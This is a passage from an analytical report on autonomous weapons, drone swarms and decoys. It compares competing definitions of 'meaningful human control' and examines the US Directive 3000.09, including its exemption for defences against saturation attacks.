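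Drones in a swarm may also change roles. Russia's Parodiya decoys are unarmed throughout their flight. In a swarm of identical armed drones, one could act as a decoy until a radar switched on, report the radar's position, and then attack it or leave the attack to another drone. Swarmer's software already does a small part of this by selecting which drone strikes first and adapting if a battery runs low. None of the trials in the table combined decoy, reconnaissance and attack roles against an air defence.

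If drones could change roles, a defender who had correctly identified a decoy could no longer ignore it, because it might attack a minute later. The attacker's operator would not know at launch which drone was going to strike, and the drone that struck might never have detected the target with its own sensors. If the scout misidentified a vehicle, a second drone could destroy it based on the scout's report, even if the second drone had a good camera.

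### Can limits restore control?

One reply is that the operator doesn't need to predict how the swarm will behave. A person can restrict the area, the time, the type of target and the number of attacks, as a draft rule in the Geneva talks would require, and let the drones organise themselves within those limits. If ten armed drones can fly only over a certain five square kilometres for 15 minutes, they cannot cause more than ten explosions, or any outside that area. This is the strongest argument for limits, because it holds even when nobody understands the group's behaviour.

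It holds only if the limits are built into each drone. If a commander allows five attacks, the swarm keeps a shared count, and jamming splits the group before the first attack, each half may still show five remaining and the total could reach ten. Arming only five drones would solve that problem. A limit on area requires each drone to determine its position, which is difficult when an enemy is jamming satellite navigation. The pickups in the June trial stood outside the permitted zone, but the software choosing targets for some of the drones still proposed them. A separate position check might have blocked the attacks.

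Limits on the type of target depend on the software recognising targets correctly, and one error can affect every drone in the group. If the software confuses a Chevrolet with a military truck, 20 drones running it may destroy 20 civilian vehicles. Even without a shared error, if each of 20 attacks has an independent 2 per cent chance of harming civilians, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least one will. A commander who authorises all 20 at launch has to weigh the combined risk.

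A swarm can make the limit on search time easier to set. If a single drone needs five hours to search an area, 20 drones that divide it evenly need only 15 minutes, and far fewer trucks and people will move in that time. A commander could therefore predict what the swarm would find more accurately than the user of a Harpy that searches for several hours.

As with the Harpy, such limits may be enough over open sea, but over a town they leave too much of the decision to the weapon. A person could check ten proposed targets in under two minutes, at ten seconds each, so with a group of that size and a working link, the operator could approve each attack as well as set the limits.

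## The demand for meaningful human control and the arguments about it

The demand for meaningful human control would require people to keep enough knowledge, time and power over each use of force to be responsible for it. Human approval alone doesn't ensure this, because an operator who spends ten seconds on each target that a swarm identifies may approve every attack while knowing almost nothing about any of them. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and people have argued ever since about what it requires.

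### What Article 36 asked for

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to the British government, which had just promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. The promise was hard to reconcile with the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note, which described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds. The ministry wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step", and "entirely legal" if the system could properly assess the rules of war. It thought the necessary artificial intelligence would be available in less than 15 years, by 2026.

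Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some of the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission. If that counts as human control, a promise of human control excludes nothing. The group therefore added the word "meaningful" and listed what it would take:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, the reason the system has proposed a particular object, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects.
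- **Action.** A person has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may cover several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need someone to consider the target and its surroundings at the time. It did not explain how to count attacks, although this limit depends on the count. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

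The words "over individual attacks" soon dropped out of use. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that the shortened phrase, "meaningful human control", could mean control over weapon systems, over critical functions such as selecting targets, or over each attack. For example, a general who can order every Harpy back to its depot controls the weapon system, but does not control which radar a Harpy already in the air will attack.

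### Later definitions

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how armed forces already use weapons. They thought a definition would be useless if it outlawed weapons that nobody objects to. They therefore rejected a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, which wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of aborting the attack. They replied that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone from a sling. They also argued that a human can fire a weapon without any meaningful control, as when a person in a room presses the firing button whenever a light bulb comes on.

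Their own definition of meaningful human control has three components: people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and proper design, testing and training give them effective control over it.

Horowitz and Scharre counted supervised air defences, which at least 30 countries had, as under human control because people decide when to switch them on and can switch them off. Yet in a footnote they cited the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of an accountability gap. The two statements are compatible if Patriot did not meet the training requirement for control, since the Army had not taught its crews to expect misclassified aircraft. But then whether a weapon counts as under control depends heavily on training, which an outsider can hardly check.

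In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based their definition on philosophical work about free will and the kind of control over an action that makes a person responsible for it. They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the people and machines together respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is how they would respond if the facts were different. A method of checking for children at a target passes if it would report children when they were there and not when they weren't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies. It gave the right answers only because most wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

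Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may hold that person responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. With a weapon, the choice may have come hours before the strike. The condition fails when the people who understand the weapon are not the ones who accept responsibility for it. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

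Neither condition requires anyone to watch the attack. An attack can also meet both conditions and still be wrong, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon against civilians is in control of it but still guilty. The account leaves open whose reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) approaches human control by listing limits on the weapon. Since 2021 it has wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The original position, reprinted in ICRC (2022), called for limits on the situations of use "such as" keeping the weapons away from civilians and civilian objects. A position paper of March 2026 (ICRC, 2026) hardened the wording by replacing "such as" with "namely", which made this example the required limit. The paper also calls for limits on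 the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and for effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to limit autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, such as missile radars, which are military wherever they are. This would exclude bridges and houses, even while soldiers' use of them makes them lawful targets.

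The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, its representative Laurent Gisel told Al-Monitor (2026). He described unpredictable weapons as those whose operators "cannot adequately predict" the effects of using force, but "adequately" leaves room for disagreement about which weapons qualify. When the ICRC first announced its position, Scharre told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate about what counts as unpredictable.

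### Who answers for a wrong attack

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made the best-known argument from responsibility six years before Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, run by advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom to try for the war crime. He argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned that the system might choose wrong targets, or if it learned from experience in ways they couldn't predict. Punishing the commander would be unfair because the commander did not control the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

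Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. They argue that when child soldiers kill, the adults who armed them are clearly responsible, because they gave a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it. In their view, a commander who launches a weapon that is unfit for its task is responsible in the same way.

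Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap in responsibility remains. They compare weapons to bridges, which engineers build to withstand certain loads and floods, and they call the required reliability the tolerance level. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Likewise, a well-made weapon could kill the wrong people without anyone having done wrong. They want governments to set the tolerance levels.

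For today's weapons, Simpson and Müller have the better argument. Sparrow himself likens existing systems to long-range artillery, whose users answer for shells that go astray, and a Harpy that compares signals with a stored list has no values of its own to act on. But their example of a bridge is a poor model for a weapon that an enemy is trying to deceive. Unlike a flood, an enemy looks for conditions that the weapon's testers left out and creates them on purpose, so the weapon may spend much of a war outside its tolerance level. Setting that level also takes data. Regulators can judge an antimalarial drug, another of their examples, by how many patients in a large population have hallucinations, but American Patriots carried out only 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign.

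*Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, makes the stronger claim that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That may be true, but human supervision does not by itself ensure accountability. People supervised both Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and US Central Command disciplined nobody.

### Dignity and the people inside the target

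Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. They think a person about to die is owed at least a human decision. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that we treat enemies "like vermin" if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he rests more of his case on whether using a weapon expresses respect for the people it is used against. Article 36 calls reducing people to objects for a sensor to detect "an affront to human dignity".

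The usual reply is that armies already kill people in ways that show no more respect than autonomous weapons do. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to Sparrow in the same journal, argues that the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. A gunner who shells a map reference 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the individuals there. This is a good answer to the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful, but it will not persuade someone who thinks the shelling is disrespectful too.

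The dignity argument does not apply when an interceptor destroys a Gerbera, because nobody is on board. A radar is a harder case because it usually has a crew. A Harpy's target profile is a radar signal, so the weapon falls outside the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target humans directly, but it may still kill the soldiers in the radar cabin. It is not obvious why their dignity should depend on whether the sensor was set to detect them or their equipment. The ICRC's distinction is easier to defend as a way of protecting civilians, because software can recognise a missile radar more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a civilian.

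### Legal judgement and whether existing law is enough

Article 36 argued that proportionality requires a moral judgement from each commander, because nobody can calculate the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive. It also argued that the law develops as people debate these judgements. The British doctrine note had described proportionality and distinction as problems "difficult for a machine to solve". Article 36 thought this description wrongly assumed that they have a solution.

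One answer is that people can make the judgement in advance. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks NATO's targeting procedures could keep an autonomous weapon under control with nobody involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss his proposal, agree that control need not be close in time to the strike. But they doubt that commanders could weigh everything the procedures take for granted, including how the weapon behaves in the particular terrain, whether an enemy could tamper with it and whether anyone could switch it off in time. The argument from legal judgement is therefore strong where the surroundings may change between the decision and the strike, as in the dispute over the Harpy, and weak over open sea.

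The British government objected more generally that existing law was sufficient. IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported in 2013 that Britain was alone among 26 states in saying so at the UN Human Rights Council. Article 36 replied that if existing law already forbids attacks without human control, Britain loses nothing by supporting a treaty that makes this explicit. If existing law allows such attacks, as the doctrine note suggested, it argued that the promise to Parliament rests only on government policy and the law needs to change.

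The dilemma leaves out a third position, which ministers may well have held. Existing law could allow such attacks in some conditions and forbid them in others, so a general requirement would also prohibit lawful attacks. This position is coherent, but it would be more convincing if lawyers agreed on the conditions, and they do not even agree on whether the duty to verify a target ends at launch. The ICRC has the better case on this narrow point. It accepts that the law already restricts autonomous weapons but says that it "does not provide all the answers".

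### Escalation

The worry about escalation is that machines could start or widen a war before any leader knew of it. For example, an unarmed foam decoy might stray across a tense border where two states have forces. An automatic battery could fire at it, and a loitering munition on the other side could then detect the battery's radar and destroy it. Soldiers would be dead within minutes, even though each system had worked as designed.

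Horowitz and Scharre describe a related danger, which they call a problem of controllability. A fault in an autonomous weapon could make it attack many wrong targets, whereas a confused gunner is more likely to make one mistake at a time. Sparrow adds that competition makes the danger hard to avoid, because a weapon that waits for a person will lose to one that doesn't. Once one state removes the person, the others have a strong incentive to follow.

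However, people also start fights by mistake, as an F-16 pilot did in 2003 by firing at a Patriot radar. Uncrewed weapons can even make restraint easier. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

No known war has begun with an exchange between automatic weapons, so both sides are mostly reasoning from imagined cases. The argument seems strongest for weapons that strike back at a radar or launcher on someone else's territory, and is much weaker for interceptors that can only hit objects over the defender's own ground. Requiring human approval would help in the border example if it gave an officer time to find out that the first contact was a decoy, but it would do little if the officer had only thirty seconds and no new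 information.

### Would machines obey the law better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that insisting on human control may lead to more civilian deaths. His 2010 paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* draws on a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Arkin thinks machines could do better, since they need not feel anger or fear. They need not protect themselves either, so they can hold fire when it is unclear what the target is.

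Arkin heavily qualifies this claim in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, where he writes that machines could surpass soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the machines met international standards. His laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation, so he was comparing real soldiers with machines that did not yet exist. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation and no better results for civilians. This is a fair warning about promises of precision, but it does not test Arkin's claim, because people chose most of the targets in those wars.

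The air defence cases give Arkin some support. He cites the *Vincennes* as a case of people seeing what they expected to see, and software acting on the ship's accurate data might not have shot down the airliner. The Tornado case is mixed, because Patriot's software made the original mistake and removing the crew would not have prevented it. But an uncrewed battery could have waited, risking only equipment, and waiting would probably have saved the aircraft.

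Being able to risk the machine is no longer an advantage when the battery is protecting other people. The 28 soldiers who died at Dhahran in 1991 needed Patriot to fire, and a machine that could be sacrificed would not have helped them. A machine's lack of fear also does not help it recognise a decoy, because a decoy can look like an aircraft even to an operator who is not afraid.

### The pilot who never sees the target

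Merel Ekelhof, who spoke with more than 50 practitioners for her research, doubts that people operating ordinary weapons have the kind of control campaigners want to preserve. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog that gives her view and not the organisation's, she describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have already chosen the compound, checked that it is a lawful target and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot flies within range and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment of it.

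Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people at different stages, and that a rule about the operator and the weapon would address the wrong part of the process. An article from the Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, extends the point to the people who design a weapon and the planner who allows it into an area.

This defeats any definition that considers only the person who presses the button. Article 36 is less exposed because its 2013 list of those who need information includes the people who plan the attack. In Ekelhof's example, somebody did choose the compound. The people in the chain collectively knew which buildings would be attacked, and several of them had checked those buildings. The people who launch a Harpy might not know, even collectively, which radar it will attack. Showing that control is distributed therefore does not show that nobody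 needs to choose a weapon's target.

Spreading control among several people also creates the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which each person assumes that someone else has dealt with the weapon's limits. In April 2003, the tactical director ordered the Patriot launchers to be made ready, but others in the chain had set the firing mode.

### Is the phrase too vague?

Ekelhof complains in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that, when it comes to meaningful human control, "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that, without a clear definition, it risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". The official alternatives are no more precise. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the draft text in Geneva refers to context-appropriate human judgement and control, which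 some participants wanted to strengthen, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will.

Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" can point out that the law of war already depends on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible". Armed forces can apply those words because they have decades of manuals, training and court judgments to draw on. "Meaningful" has no such history, and would acquire one only if states adopted it and then argued about cases. Its vagueness is therefore not a decisive objection to putting the phrase in a treaty. But for now, two governments can both promise meaningful human control and mean incompatible things, as two examples show.

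The verdicts on these examples are this report's own analysis. Article 36, the ICRC and the scholars have not applied any definition to the examples, and each might dispute the verdicts.

### Forty armed drones and sixty decoys

A commander sends 40 armed drones and 60 decoys against a network of air defence radars. The decoys imitate fighters and fly ahead to make the crews switch on their radars. Like the Harpy, the armed drones pick out radars by themselves, and nobody can recall them.

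None of the definitions restricts the decoys themselves, since a decoy applies no force. But using decoys can mean that the commander knows less at launch about what the armed drones will hit. Suppose the planners have located 12 radars and checked what stands near each of them. When the decoys arrive, 20 radars begin to transmit. If the 40 armed drones spread themselves evenly, 16 of them will dive on the eight radars whose surroundings nobody has checked. The commander sent the decoys to expose hidden radars, and the more they expose, the more armed drones will attack places that nobody has checked.

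In an empty desert this hardly matters. An attack there meets Horowitz and Scharre's definition if the weapon has passed realistic tests and the commander knows that only military radars of this type could be in the area. It then also meets the conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, because although the drones cannot respond to the presence of civilians, the commander has chosen a place where they won't have to. The two philosophers accept this kind of solution for automated cars, which could have their own lanes to keep them away from cyclists.

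The raid meets Article 36's requirements only if it counts as one attack, because if each dive counts separately, the commander lacks information about 16 of them. The raid satisfies the ICRC's limits on targets and places, but not its demand for timely intervention and deactivation, because nobody can stop these drones once they are in the air. Horowitz and Scharre expressly reject that demand because many ordinary weapons could not meet it.

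If the network lies among villages, the raid fails under all four. Nobody has looked at the houses around the eight newly revealed radars, and the drones would attack a radar even if it stood beside a clinic.

### Two minutes and a hundred contacts

An air defence crew at a military base sees 100 contacts, some armed and some decoys, two minutes before the first arrives. A single operator has an average of 1.2 seconds to assess each one in that time. The crew can approve every shot, or it can switch to automatic fire and stop the system if something looks wrong.

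Approving every shot may satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's definition less well than authorising the system to fire for a set period, even though it seems to involve more control. An operator who presses a button every 1.2 seconds because a symbol has appeared closely resembles the person watching the light bulb. A crew that confirms that the airspace is closed and every friendly aircraft has landed, and then lets the system fire for two minutes, has made one informed decision. This reasoning also fits Article 36's wording if the defence against the raid counts as a single attack, though the group might well reject that reading.

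Using the system in closed airspace also satisfies the tracking condition. The crew's reasons are to stop the armed drones and to spare friendly forces and civilians, and the system serves both even if it wastes interceptors on decoys. The tracing condition depends on whether the crew understands how the software can fail. The ICRC's limits are probably met too, since the targets are military objects and the crew can halt all firing, although it could not pick out a single bad shot in time to stop it.

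If the base were beside a working airport, none of the definitions would be met, because an airliner could be among the contacts and 1.2 seconds is too short to find it.

| Definition | Radars in a desert | Radars among villages | Base in closed airspace | Base beside an airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Only if the raid is one attack | No | Only if the defence is one attack | No |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | No | Yes, with automatic fire and a trained crew | No |
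| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes | No | Yes, with a trained crew | No |
| ICRC | No, as nobody can recall the drones | No | Probably | No |

More of these verdicts depend on the surroundings than on the weapon. Where the definitions disagree, they differ over how to count attacks or whether an attack can be stopped. If a treaty used the phrase "meaningful human control" without settling those two questions, the desert raid would be lawful for some of its members and unlawful for others.

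### Approving every shot on false data

Horowitz and Scharre agree with the two philosophers in every column of the table, but would probably disagree with them about a crew that approves every shot and is deceived every time. Syrian missile crews came close to this in 1982, when they fired most of their available missiles at Israeli decoys.

Horowitz and Scharre consider a fighter pilot to be in control when firing at an aircraft too far away to see, although everything the pilot knows comes from sensors and computers. They ask that the person have enough information to act lawfully, given what he or she knows. By that standard, the Syrian crews were in control and made a mistake. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, by contrast, give aircraft crashes caused by faulty sensor data as examples of failed tracking. The Syrian crews would have fired whether the object was a jet or a decoy designed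 to be mistaken for one, so their decisions did not respond to the fact that mattered.

A simple way to measure this is to subtract the chance that the operator approves a shot at a decoy from the chance that the operator approves a shot at an armed drone:

*T* = P(approve | armed) − P(approve | decoy)

Suppose 40 of the 100 contacts are armed, and the operator sees only identical symbols. If the operator approves every shot, both probabilities are 1 and *T* is zero, so the approvals have no effect on which objects the missiles hit. If a camera then leads the operator to approve shots at 90 per cent of the armed drones and 20 per cent of the decoys, *T* rises to 0.7. The operator approves 48 shots, of which 36, or 75 per cent, are at armed drones, compared with 40 per cent before.

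Someone can still be responsible when *T* is zero. When they joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, several states declared that commanders should be judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so a deceived crew need not have done anything wrong. Sparrow asked in 2007 whether we could still hold a pilot responsible for firing because an artificial intelligence had wrongly labelled an icon as hostile, and thought we would then have to ask who was responsible for the label. With a decoy, the enemy is partly responsible for the label. Israel's planners could largely decide when Syria's launchers would be empty, which gave them a kind of control over Syrian missiles that the Syrian crews had lost.

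Not everyone who is deceived has lost control. Deception is as old as war, so no army has ever met a definition of control that rules it out, and such a definition would be open to the objection that Horowitz and Scharre made to requiring full situational awareness. The measure *T* also ignores whether a crew has knowingly accepted that it will shoot at decoys. It is zero for a Ukrainian crew that fires a cheap interceptor at every drone, but that crew knows that perhaps a third of the drones are decoys and has decided that shooting at all of them is worth the price. The crew is not misled about the decision it is making, even though the decoys hide what each object is.

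A crew loses that kind of control when it does not suspect decoys or has too few missiles to fire at every contact. It also loses it when one of the contacts may be an airliner, because any sensible policy must then take into account what each object is. In all these situations, approving each shot individually helps only if the person approving it can get information that the decoy has not falsified.

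## The US directive on autonomous weapons and its exception for saturation attacks

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the phrase US military rules use instead of "meaningful human control". It also requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons twice. Some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from that review. An enemy can use decoys to turn a small attack into a saturation attack cheaply, and so help create the conditions in which an exempt weapon may fire by itself.

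The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, described the revision as the first major update since 2012, when he had led the group that drafted the original. Michael Horowitz, his co-author on meaningful human control, ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023. He called the revision "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flow chart and a new working group, but a second article by Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits, which supports Horowitz's description. The revision also dropped the word "human" from "a human operator" in the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted. This small edit is less alarming than it looks, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

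### Judgement instead of control

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement, in the American sense, means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that the "appropriate" level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

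On this reading, a commander who sends a Harpy over an empty desert may exercise enough judgement, while an operator who approves a hundred identical symbols one by one may exercise hardly any. The American wording therefore emphasises the decision, as it should. But it sets no minimum level of judgement, so it is hard to name a weapon that would clearly fail the standard. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that in 2016 American diplomats described the standard as deliberately vague.

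The rest of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The Patriot director who ordered the launchers to "ready" in 2003 needed that information.

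Weapons must also work against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures, and the glossary lists decoys among the causes of failure. Whether a shot at a decoy counts as an "unintended engagement" depends on what the commander wanted. The decoy was an intended target if the commander had decided to shoot at every drone, but the same shot may be a failure, even though it hurt nobody, if the plan was to save missiles for armed drones.

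The directive does not ban any class of weapon. Horowitz said so in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service repeated it in March 2026 because news reports often claimed otherwise. The directive would allow even an autonomous weapon that targets people, which the ICRC wants to prohibit, if it was lawful and senior officials approved it.

### What the senior review examines

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. They check whether the weapon's design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to "non-targets". They also look at the testing plans and a preliminary legal review.

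Officials review the weapon again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. By then, the weapon must have been tested under realistic conditions and undergone a full legal review, and its operators must be trained. The officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

An approval covers only what the officials examined. If the software, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. In principle, a new kind of decoy could be enough to require one.

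The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports these officials. Its members come from the Pentagon's policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. On request, it also advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs senior review, but it does not grant approval itself. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), retelling a Guardian article, says the Pentagon has set up an autonomous weapons working group, possibly this one.

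The Pentagon has not published how it would classify most of the weapons in the earlier cases, but the directive's text suggests the following results if someone proposed them today.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed MALD decoy | Unarmed platform | No, the directive does not apply |
| HARM fired at a chosen radar | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Yes |
| Mini Harpy with both modes | Autonomous in one mode | Yes |
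| Phalanx on a crewed warship | Operator-supervised | No, exempt |

The Harpy does not count as semi-autonomous because its user selects only a class of target, and the glossary's definition of a "specific target group" excludes a general class or type. If the US Army bought a weapon from Palladyne that picked out radars by itself, the three officials would have to approve it.

The directive does not settle what a swarm may do when the group it was sent to attack scatters. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent after a particular formation of tanks that a drone spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, or whether that would turn an attack on a specific group into an attack on a class of targets. Truck-mounted radars that drive off in different directions would raise the same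 problem.

### How decoys can create a saturation attack

The main exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment, not people, in "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must protect a staffed base, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. The weapon can be elsewhere, connected by a network.

The Pentagon decides whether a weapon qualifies for the exception before development and again before fielding, based on its intended use, so an enemy raid does not cancel a review. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempted weapon in other ways. Whether they may switch on automatic fire during a raid can therefore depend on whether the raid is time-critical or a saturation attack, and the directive defines neither term.

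Suppose a crew at a base has 200 seconds and needs ten seconds to check each contact and approve a shot, so it can handle 20 contacts. If 15 armed drones arrive, the crew can approve every shot. The attacker then adds six decoys at $10,000 each, the price of a Gerbera, which brings the total to 21 contacts, one more than the crew can check. For $60,000, and without adding any armed drones, the attacker has given the crew grounds to let the weapon choose its targets. An attacker might want this in order to draw interceptors onto decoys or make the weapon fire at one of the defender's own aircraft.

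Decoys make less difference when the armed attack is already time-critical, as it can be with a single fast missile and perhaps with a jet-powered drone. They make the most difference when the armed drones are slow, like the Geran-2.

Decoys may have a larger effect on what the Pentagon buys. Once planners expect hundreds of drones and decoys in every raid, they can honestly describe almost any new air defence as a weapon against saturation attacks, so more weapons qualify for the exemption without any change to its wording.

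A separate exemption, for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. This is odd, because operators can more easily wait when only a machine is at risk.

Supervision is also hard to rely on, because the directive's definition requires that operators can stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", yet the exemption is meant for attacks that leave people little time. If a weapon fires every two seconds and the operator takes ten seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, the weapon will fire five more shots after the wrong one.

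### Are the exempted weapons safe enough?

Supporters of the exemption usually reply that these weapons are defensive, supervised and already tested. The weapons protect a known place, and armed forces have used ones like the Phalanx for decades. The exemption also removes only the senior review. The weapon must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, its operators must be trained, and the armed services must record why it qualifies.

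The timing of a senior review also supports the reply. The review takes place long before any attack, so it would not give the operator more time or better information during a raid.

Senior review could improve the display, settings and training that the operator has when an attack comes. Senior officials would have to ask about aircraft and people that are not targets, and they would have to review the weapon again after a major change in the enemy's decoys. If a weapon is exempt, the armed services have to watch for such changes themselves and retest it if needed.

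The weakest part of the reply is the claim that exempted weapons are "already tested". Army tests had shown before 2003 that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training left this out. The Pentagon's testing office may also have less capacity, since the 2026 budget request proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In November 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If ordinary approvals become lighter, exempted weapons lose some of the scrutiny that was supposed to make the senior review unnecessary.

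The exemption is easy to justify for a base in closed airspace, but much harder near a working airport or on a route that friendly aircraft use. Limiting the weapon to equipment targets does not help there, because an aircraft with people inside is still equipment. The directive treats both situations alike. The Pentagon could keep the exemption for closed airspace and require a senior review everywhere else.

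### Changes under way in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify its defence committees of any change within 30 days, but the notice need not be public.

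The memorandum calls for AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This definition is closer to human control than the directive's wording. But the memorandum also orders faster adoption. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would prevent a hurried rewrite of the policy from endangering American and allied troops.

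A bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write the review process into law and define "appropriate levels of human judgment" in more detail. Liang reports that weapons would have to let humans supervise them and intervene, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

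The Pentagon is building a headquarters for drone warfare, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Pentagon aims to choose its commander by 7 January and have it operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange".

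A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress does not act, the memo says, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

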